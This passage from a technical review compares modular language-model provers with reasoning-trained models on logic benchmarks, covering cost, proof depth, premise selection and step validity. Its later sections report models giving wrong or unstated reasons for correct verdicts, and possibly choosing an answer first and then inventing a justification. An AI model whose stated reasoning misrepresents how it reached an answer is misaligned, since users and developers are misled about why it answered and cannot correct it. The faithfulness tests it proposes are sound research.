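| Gemma 3 12B with Z3, one example and repair | 1,293 | 28 | 99.3 |
| Falcon 3 10B with Z3, one example and repair | 1,342 | 26 | 98.3 |

McGinness and Baumgartner put the cost of the small models with Z3 at about 20% of DeepSeek R1's. Their figures range from 13% to 36%, depending on which prompts are compared. Z3 needed 300–400 milliseconds of processor time for both tests, nearly all of it spent starting up and loading the problem.

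Most of the saving comes from using smaller models. With three examples in its prompt, Phi-4 processed almost as many tokens as DeepSeek R1, but each token needed less than half the computation. The study has no results for the small models without Z3, so it doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from the solver. It also has no small reasoning-trained model for comparison.

PrOntoQA suits this approach because its sentences are much easier to translate than FOLIO's. When McGinness and Baumgartner replaced the concept names in PrOntoQA with new ones, Falcon's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, which suggests that the dataset was in its training data. Phi-4 and Gemma stayed above 99%.

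### Imitating the modules in one call

Another way to save calls is to have one model write out everything the modules would have done. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, label every sentence in the problem and give the model worked examples in a notation that resembles a program. With the labels used here, proof B would look roughly like this:

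```
KB = {}
=> F2 = "Anne is rough"
KB = {Anne is rough}
=> F(KB("Anne is rough"), R4) => "Anne is kind"
KB = {Anne is rough, Anne is kind}
=> F(KB("Anne is kind"), R3) => "Anne is young"
KB = {Anne is rough, Anne is kind, Anne is young}
=> Validate("Anne is young", KB("Anne is young")) = True
```

KB is the list of facts collected so far, and F stands for applying a rule. Each line that starts with F combines selection and inference, and Validate serves as the halter. The model writes all of this in one call, with the whole problem in its context.

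| Correct answers, % | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, symbolic-aided | FOLIO, chain of thought | FOLIO, symbolic-aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 77.1 | 67.6 | 74.5 |

The gains on ProofWriter are large, but the baseline was weak, since Qwen3-8B did slightly better with no reasoning (60.0%) than with chain of thought. GPT-4 came close to Logic-LM, DetermLR and SymbCoT, which make several calls or use a solver. With GPT-4 as their model, these three systems scored between 79.2% and 82.5% on ProofWriter. They scored between 75.5% and 83.3% on FOLIO, where the additional calls may be more useful.

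The three smaller models did worse on FOLIO with the new notation than with chain of thought. Nguyen and colleagues explain that chain of thought can draw on outside knowledge, for example that the tennis player Djokovic is a famous athlete, while their method keeps to the stated rules. Their method is therefore better for a user who wants a proof from the given premises, though a user who only wants an answer may prefer chain of thought.

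A proof written in one call can still use many tokens, because the model rewrites the whole list of facts after each step. A five-step proof from one starting fact produces lists with 21 entries in total, and a 20-step proof produces 231. But accuracy fell when Nguyen and colleagues removed the lists, which they say help the model avoid loops.

In a 2026 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues tried to improve the method without adding model calls. A label such as "Rule14" can appear far from the sentence it refers to, so they adjusted the model's attention to make each label draw more on its own sentence and less on the others. Attention determines how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. They made this adjustment only while the model processed the prompt, and describe the added computation as negligible. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 79.7% to 82.5%, a gain of 17 questions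 out of 600, but Phi-4 did not improve. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so users can't apply it to a closed model through a company's interface.

The notation makes a trace easier to read and check, since a program could confirm that R4 exists and that "Anne is rough" is already on the list. But as with other proofs written in one call, nothing guarantees that the trace's steps are valid or that the answer depends on them.

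### When the extra calls pay for checking

Whether a modular run takes more compute than a long answer from a reasoning-trained model depends mainly on model size and the amount of search. The hypothetical 4,020-token, three-step run described earlier would take about 56 trillion FLOPs on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with DeepSeek R1's 148 trillion on PrOntoQA. On a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same run would take about twice as much compute as DeepSeek R1's answer. Beam search with three traces and ten candidates would need 70 candidate steps, which would raise the total on the 7-billion-parameter model to about 1,300 trillion FLOPs, even without the value function.

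The modular run might still finish sooner than DeepSeek R1, since it writes only 120 tokens and a model reads much faster than it writes. McGinness and Baumgartner did not measure waiting times, because the models ran on different companies' servers. Their token counts come from models from June 2025, and newer models may write more or less before they answer.

The extra calls can improve accuracy when the model often fails on its own, as beam search did for Creswell and Shanahan's system on deep proofs. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that a small model may need a task such as rule selection broken into even smaller parts, while a stronger one could handle several parts in a single call.

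The 2025 models already answer nearly all short PrOntoQA problems correctly, and nearly all of their correct answers come with complete reasoning. On such problems, the additional calls provide control over the trace, because a program can keep its steps connected and take the answer from the last one.

Someone who needs a sound proof, but doesn't need to know that the answer came from it, can get one with fewer model calls. A model can write the whole proof in one call, with labels for the premises, and a verifier can then check the steps in parallel. A five-step proof would take six calls in two rounds, compared with 15 calls in 15 rounds for selection by label with a halter. If a step fails, the model has to try again, so the saving depends on how often its first proof is sound.

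## Whether reasoning-trained models have replaced modular provers

A model's first proof is much more likely to be sound now than when researchers built the first modular systems. Reasoning-trained models, which learn to write long reasoning before they answer, can plan a proof, pick its premises and draw its conclusions in one pass. Whether they make separate modules unnecessary depends on what a user wants from a prover. A model could match a pipeline's answers but reach them by unsound reasoning, or it could write sound reasoning that had little to do with how it chose its answer.

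### Answers on short and long proofs

Little room for improvement remains on short proofs in template English. The 2025 models that McGinness and Baumgartner tested already scored close to 100% on PrOntoQA questions of up to three steps.

Longer proofs are still hard. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning-trained models released between February and April 2026 on proofs up to depth 22. They wrote the rule bases in Prolog, so that ambiguous English could not cause mistakes. A depth-4 problem looks like this, with ":-" meaning "if":

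```
p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).        r(o1).   r(o2).
q(X,Y) :- r(X), t(Y).          s(o1).   v(o1).
t(X)   :- u(X).
u(X)   :- v(X).                Query: p(o1,o2)
```

Working backward from p(o1,o2), the model must prove q(o2,o1) and s(o1). Of these, s(o1) is a fact, while q(o2,o1) needs r(o2), which is also a fact, and t(o1), which follows from u(o1), which in turn follows from the fact v(o1). The proof has seven goals, four of which need a rule and three of which match a fact. The model has to account for the first rule swapping X and Y, but it never has to choose between rules, because no predicate has more than one.

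Al-Negheimish and colleagues call these proofs linear chains. The name makes them sound shorter than they are, because a rule can have several conditions and each condition may need its own derivation. The number of goals therefore grows much faster than the depth:

| Depth | Rules | Facts | Goals in a complete proof | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | about 229 | 2,543 |
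| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | about 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | about 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

These are medians, and the number of goals equals the number of different predicates because a proof has to establish each one once. Each program is used for two queries about different objects, one provable and one not. The counts imply that a proof uses all the rules but only about half the facts, although the paper describes every rule and fact as necessary.

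Al-Negheimish and colleagues set reasoning effort to high where the model allowed it, and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens (82,000 for the Qwen models). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with accuracy that stayed high up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. Most of the other models were near 50% beyond depth 10, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every question.

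So "failure beyond depth 10" means failure on proofs with hundreds of goals. If errors were independent, completing 90% of proofs would require an error rate of at most about one in 2,200 goals at depth 10 and one in 40,000 at depth 20. ProofWriter's questions, which stop at depth 5, require far less reliability. The task is still easy for a conventional program such as the interpreter SWI-Prolog, which solves the largest problems in about half a second.

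As the proofs got longer, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not a proof existed. GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

A higher token limit would probably not have helped the other models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, well under the limit. At depth 22 that is fewer than four tokens per goal, which is hardly enough to name each goal, let alone prove it. They may therefore fail partly because they stop before finishing the proof. Training could change that, as could a program that keeps asking for the next step.

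Length and depth increase together in these problems, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second test to separate them. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within the same program. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models, including one with only 4 billion parameters:

| Depth of the query | Program of matching size, % correct | Same large program for every query, % correct |
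|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Answering a depth-0 query only requires checking whether a particular fact is in the list. Putting that fact in a program of about 2,600 tokens reduced accuracy by almost 14 points. Nearly everything else in the program is a distractor for a shallow query, so this loss comes from the difficulty of finding the right premise, while the further decline down the last column comes from depth. In a statistical model of the results, these two difficulties had comparable effects.

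Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, found a similar decline with problems in template English. Each problem offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the premises. The program that generates the problems breaks the proof of each of the other three by removing or negating one premise. A model therefore can't pick the answer by checking which candidate has a matching rule, a shortcut that worked on many ProofWriter questions.

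The hardest version includes "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to anyone. GPT-4o was close to random on it by depth 8. The four reasoning-trained models tested stayed accurate to greater depths, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at depth 32. There were just 30 problems at each depth, so the exact points at which models failed are uncertain.

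Wang and colleagues also found that training can move the limit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on these problems, and measured the number of training steps (T) it needed to reach 90% accuracy on proofs up to depth D:

```
T = a × D^γ

γ = 1.05   if-then rules only
γ = 1.67   rules can also contain "and"
γ = 1.77   ... and "not"
γ = 2.11   ... and "or"
γ = 2.60   ... and can apply to anyone
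```

Doubling the depth of the problems takes about twice as much training with the simplest rules and about six times as much with the full set. Starting with shallow problems and gradually adding deeper ones reduced the amount of training needed. After training, the small model answered 40% of depth-28 problems correctly. Among the larger models that had not trained on the task, only Qwen3.5-397B matched this result.

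With the full set of rules, however, the two models trained on the deepest proofs did no better than guessing on proofs about three times as deep as their training proofs. The all-at-once ProofWriter failed in a similar way, but sooner. Reinforcement learning lets a model handle deeper proofs, but neither study found a model that could apply the same simple procedure for as long as a problem required.

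All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proof writing has improved even faster than answering. On ProofGrid, the set of formal proof tasks described earlier, Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored 400 short propositional logic proofs with both a strict checker and a tolerant one that overlooks minor slips. They also gave the models 300 finished proofs, half of them faulty, and asked whether each was correct. To get full credit for rejecting a proof, a model had to identify its first error.

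| Model | Writing, strict, % | Writing, tolerant, % | Checking, verdict only, % | Checking, with first error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 | 92 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21 | 60 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 35 | 64 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 51 | 23 |

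The best models now score near the maximum on both tasks, and they learned the proof language from a description in the prompt. The tolerant checker raised proof-writing scores by an average of 19 points across the 24 models tested. In a typical error, GPT-5.2 had the premises "B if and only if A" and "B" and needed "if B then A", but applied the rule that produces "if A then B". The tolerant checker accepts this because both directions follow from the first premise. A program that had to act on the proof would need the correct direction.

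These problems are small. Three-quarters of them have at most three basic statements, so there are at most eight combinations of true and false to check, and 90% have a known proof of 36 lines or fewer. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that ProofGrid's most difficult tasks are still far from solved.

When a strong model's proof fails even the tolerant checker, the cause is more often faulty logic than faulty notation. One such error is using a statement that is neither a premise nor an earlier conclusion, which makes the trace unconnected. In one failed proof, GPT-5 had to derive A but included it as a step without establishing it. A selection module that can only output the labels of existing sentences would have prevented this error.

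### Picking premises from medical definitions

ProofGrid supplies few irrelevant premises. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested proof writing with such premises included, using ontologies, which are large formal collections of definitions. For example, if an ontology states that every graduate is a student and every student is enrolled in some course, it implies that every graduate is enrolled in some course. Most of the questions came from Snomed CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 statements.

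For each question, the model receives a conclusion, the statements needed to prove it and some distractors with similar meanings. In a single output, it has to list the statements it will use, simplify them and write the derivation. A modular system would split this work between a selection module and an inference module. A program then checks whether the model's trace is valid and connected. Each step must follow logically and use only given statements and earlier steps that have passed.

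On Snomed CT, o4-mini got 97.2% of steps and 93.5% of whole derivations right when the prompt listed the inference rules and contained as many distractors as needed statements. The derivations averaged about eight steps. These figures leave out the 17% of outputs that were not in the required format. If those count as failures, o4-mini gave a complete, valid proof for about 78% of the questions. Qwen3-32B did best among the open models, with 72.1% of its correctly formatted derivations fully valid. The figure was 7.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is also reasoning-trained and the same size, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself make it good at proofs.

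More distractors made o4-mini much worse, here without the list of rules:

| Distractors per needed statement | Output in required format, % | Overlap with the needed statements, % | Valid steps, % | Valid derivations, % | Valid derivations as a share of all questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 92.3 | 80.3 | 74 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 73.1 | 59 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 64.3 | 50 |
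| 20 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 56.0 | 35 |

The share of valid steps barely changed, while the overlap between the statements the model chose and those it needed fell by 20 points. Selection is still the weak part, as it was in Selection-Inference in 2022, even though one model now does everything. Some of the fall in the last column may be due to the 5,000-token limit, since an output cut off by the limit could not be in the required format.

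Translating the statements into English made little difference to selection. The overlap was 96.0% in English and 99.5% in formal notation. But a program could no longer check the derivations, so the study can't show whether the steps were equally sound in English.

### Sound steps in long reasoning

These two studies graded only the finished proofs, which a model may write after long reasoning that is not graded. Wang and colleagues audited that longer reasoning. They compared the Qwen3-4B model they had trained on the full set of rules up to depth 8, with a reward for the right answer and none for good steps, to a copy trained on correct written proofs. Each model made four attempts at each of 500 new problems, and the audit covered every attempt that ended in the right answer.

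A program extracted each definite claim about an individual, such as "Alice is a mammal", and ignored claims that followed words like "suppose". A theorem prover then tested whether the premises implied each extracted claim.

| | Rewarded for answers only | Trained on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts audited | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Claims per attempt | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Claims that follow from the premises, % | 94.6 | 98.2 |
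| Attempts that state the answer as a derived claim, % | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Attempts whose earlier claims imply the answer, % | 89.4 | 97.7 |

An average attempt by the answer-trained model contains 2.7 claims that don't follow, compared with about 0.1 for the proof-trained model. The share of its claims that do follow, 94.6%, is almost as high as the proof-trained model's, but it makes nearly eight times as many claims. If errors were independent, only 6% of its attempts would be free of them, against 89% for the proof-trained model. Errors probably cluster, since one bad claim tends to lead to others, so the real share of error-free attempts should be higher than 6%, though it could still be low.

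This helps explain an apparent conflict with Chen, Zhou and Zhang, whose answer-trained model had sound reasoning behind only about a quarter of its correct answers on hard ProverQA problems. They judged each piece of reasoning as a whole, and a model can get about 95% of its claims right and still make a mistake in most of its attempts.

The audit is also more lenient than a check of each inference, because a claim passes if it is true given the premises, even if it doesn't follow from the sentences the model used to reach it. Creswell and Shanahan's trace about the red mouse would pass because the mouse was red, although the step that reached that conclusion was invalid. Restated premises would pass automatically if the program counted them as claims.

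The audit is also too strict in some ways. Long reasoning includes dead ends, and a false claim in a dead end does no harm if the final proof doesn't use it. The 10.6% of attempts whose earlier claims don't imply the answer also include some legitimate reasoning. For example, a model can sensibly answer a multiple-choice problem by ruling out the other three options, although this doesn't give the user a proof of the chosen conclusion.

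Training on proofs made the model's reasoning cleaner but lowered its scores on other tasks. Its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, and its score on a set of ZebraLogic puzzles fell from 64.7% to 4.1%. Rewarding answers instead raised these scores to 55.7% and 75.1%. The loss would matter less in a pipeline, where a module such as FaiRR's knowledge composer only has to draw one conclusion at a time.

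### Right answers for the wrong reason

An "unprovable" answer has no proof tree to check. In the Prolog problems, however, Al-Negheimish and colleagues created the unprovable query by altering one fact that its proof would need, so a model that had worked through the problem could name that fact.

They examined the depth-22 answers of two models. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable:

| Reason in GPT-5.5's summary | Answers |
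|---|---|
| The fact that was actually missing | 34 |
| Another condition, which the program does support | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| No reason | 14 |

OpenAI publishes only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the last two rows don't show that the full reasoning was bad. Summarizing is less likely to explain the 21 wrong reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose reasoning is public, named the right fact in only 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers. GPT-5.5 itself did the sorting, with a manual check of 10% of the problems, so the exact counts may be slightly off.

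Al-Negheimish and colleagues rewrote the depth-4 program as a company's access policy, which illustrates the consequences. Alice may use a system if the company has approved her for it and she has completed security training. Approval requires, among other things, that someone has confirmed her identity. If the training record were missing, a model could correctly refuse access but blame the identity check, and Alice would then try to fix the wrong problem.

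### Whether the answer came from the reasoning

The studies above graded traces but didn't test whether changing a trace would change the answer, so they can't directly establish faithfulness. Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the reasoning as "not faithful to the actual derivation", but they mean that it doesn't match the correct proof. If a model lost its place, mistakenly concluded that a fact was missing, and answered "unprovable" for that reason, its trace would be invalid but faithful.

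At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its verdict was almost the same whether or not a proof existed. The conditions it listed as missing when it rejected provable queries were all in the program. One explanation is that it settled on "unprovable" because the problem was too long, then supplied a reason. Another is that it tried to find a proof but nearly always made a mistake somewhere among the thousands of goals. The text would look the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by pointing out the supposedly missing fact and asking the model to continue. If it kept giving new reasons why the query was unprovable, it had probably settled on the verdict before finding a reason.

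A proof at depth 22 involves 5,604 goals, and a typical output has fewer than 20,000 tokens, too few to contain the whole proof. Any correct "provable" answer of that length must rest partly on work that the model didn't write down, or on a guess.

Wang and colleagues' training runs, however, suggest that long reasoning helps a model find the answer. As their answer-trained model learned, its responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, and accuracy rose as the longer reasoning appeared. In control runs that rewarded the output format or gave rewards at random, responses got shorter and accuracy hardly changed. These results don't show that any particular step in a trace affected the answer.

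The proof-trained model's proofs are cleaner than the other model's, but they may reveal less about how it chose among the four candidates. It solved 97.3% of the problems in the separate test set, and its traces in the audit averaged only 6.6 claims. Traces that short have little room to investigate the three wrong candidates, so the model probably did much of the choosing before or while it wrote the first few steps. The proofs are enough for a user who only needs to know that the conclusion follows, but a developer trying to predict when the model will fail would learn more from the other model's messier reasoning.

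A more direct test would edit one intermediate conclusion, have the model continue from the edited text, and record whether the answer changed. In the Anne example, the experimenter could replace "Anne is kind" with "Anne is not kind". But this test is hard to interpret when the model still has access to the premises. A model that reasons well would detect that the new sentence contradicts R4 and F2, correct it, and give the same answer. It would then appear to have ignored its trace, when it had checked the trace against the premises.

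Another possible test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert believes the answer is "false", and looks for cases in which the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Such cases would show that a trace can omit something that determined the answer. They would show less about ordinary deduction questions, which contain no such hint and give the model everything it needs for a proof. Clark and colleagues ran a test closer to the normal task in 2020, in which they removed a necessary premise. That test measures whether the answer depends on the premises, so a model could pass it even if it wrote its reasoning after reaching the answer.

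### What a pipeline still adds

The original argument for modular reasoning was that language models could reliably draw one conclusion but could not link several. That argument is now much weaker for short proofs. When there are few distractors, o4-mini picks almost exactly the right premises in the same output as its proof. Claude Opus 4.5 writes proofs that pass a strict checker 93% of the time. Even before these models, He and Roy found that with GPT-4o, Selection-Inference did slightly worse than chain of thought.

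A pipeline of language-model calls wouldn't necessarily do better on very long proofs. By the earlier formula, LAMBADA could need about 25,000 calls for a depth-20 Prolog proof. If its modules made one uncorrected error per thousand goals, it would complete such a proof less than 2% of the time. Its program would at least track the remaining goals, so it would not stop after 20,000 tokens. But if a problem is already in Prolog, or in template English that a model can reliably translate into Prolog, it makes more sense to run Prolog.

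A program can also give a single model some of a pipeline's protections by checking the labels and steps of its finished proof. If the model had to name the missing fact in a fixed format whenever it answered "unprovable", a program could look that fact up. This would have exposed many of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false rejections, because the conditions it reported as missing were present. The check is easy in these rule bases because each predicate has only one rule. If there were several rules for "kind", the model would have to show that all of them fail.

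These checks can't make the answer depend on the proof. FaiRR and the iterative ProofWriter return "true" only if some step produced the statement. A single model can return "true" with a bad proof, and a checker can only reject the result afterwards. That is enough for many users, but the difference matters when someone wants to know why the system gave its answer, or to correct one step and get the answer that follows.

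Pipelines also make it easier to abstain, though the difference is smaller than it used to be. On Snomed CT questions in English, o4-mini recognised insufficient premises with an F1 score of about 0.93, whether one statement was missing or four. In the Prolog tests, by contrast, models reported gaps that did not exist. The ontology questions were far shorter, so a model's "not enough information" may be trustworthy on short problems but nearly worthless on long ones. LAMBADA can also wrongly answer "unknown" if a module misses a fact, but it records every goal it tried, so a person can find the one that failed and ask about it again.

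Scores from different papers can't show how much the pipeline itself contributes, because the models and questions differ. Canoğlu and Qara's comparison is more informative because they ran the same five recent models with and without their solver. They found average gains of 7.5 points on FOLIO and 13.8 on ProverQA. Those gains came from adding a checker and a second attempt to a proof the model had already written, not from dividing each step into selection and inference. To isolate the effect of that division, an experiment would have to give one reasoning-trained model the same token budget inside and outside a modular pipeline, allow it to abstain in both, and grade the proofs as well as the answers. The questions should include many distractors, because o4-mini's selection failed on such questions while its individual steps remained mostly sound.
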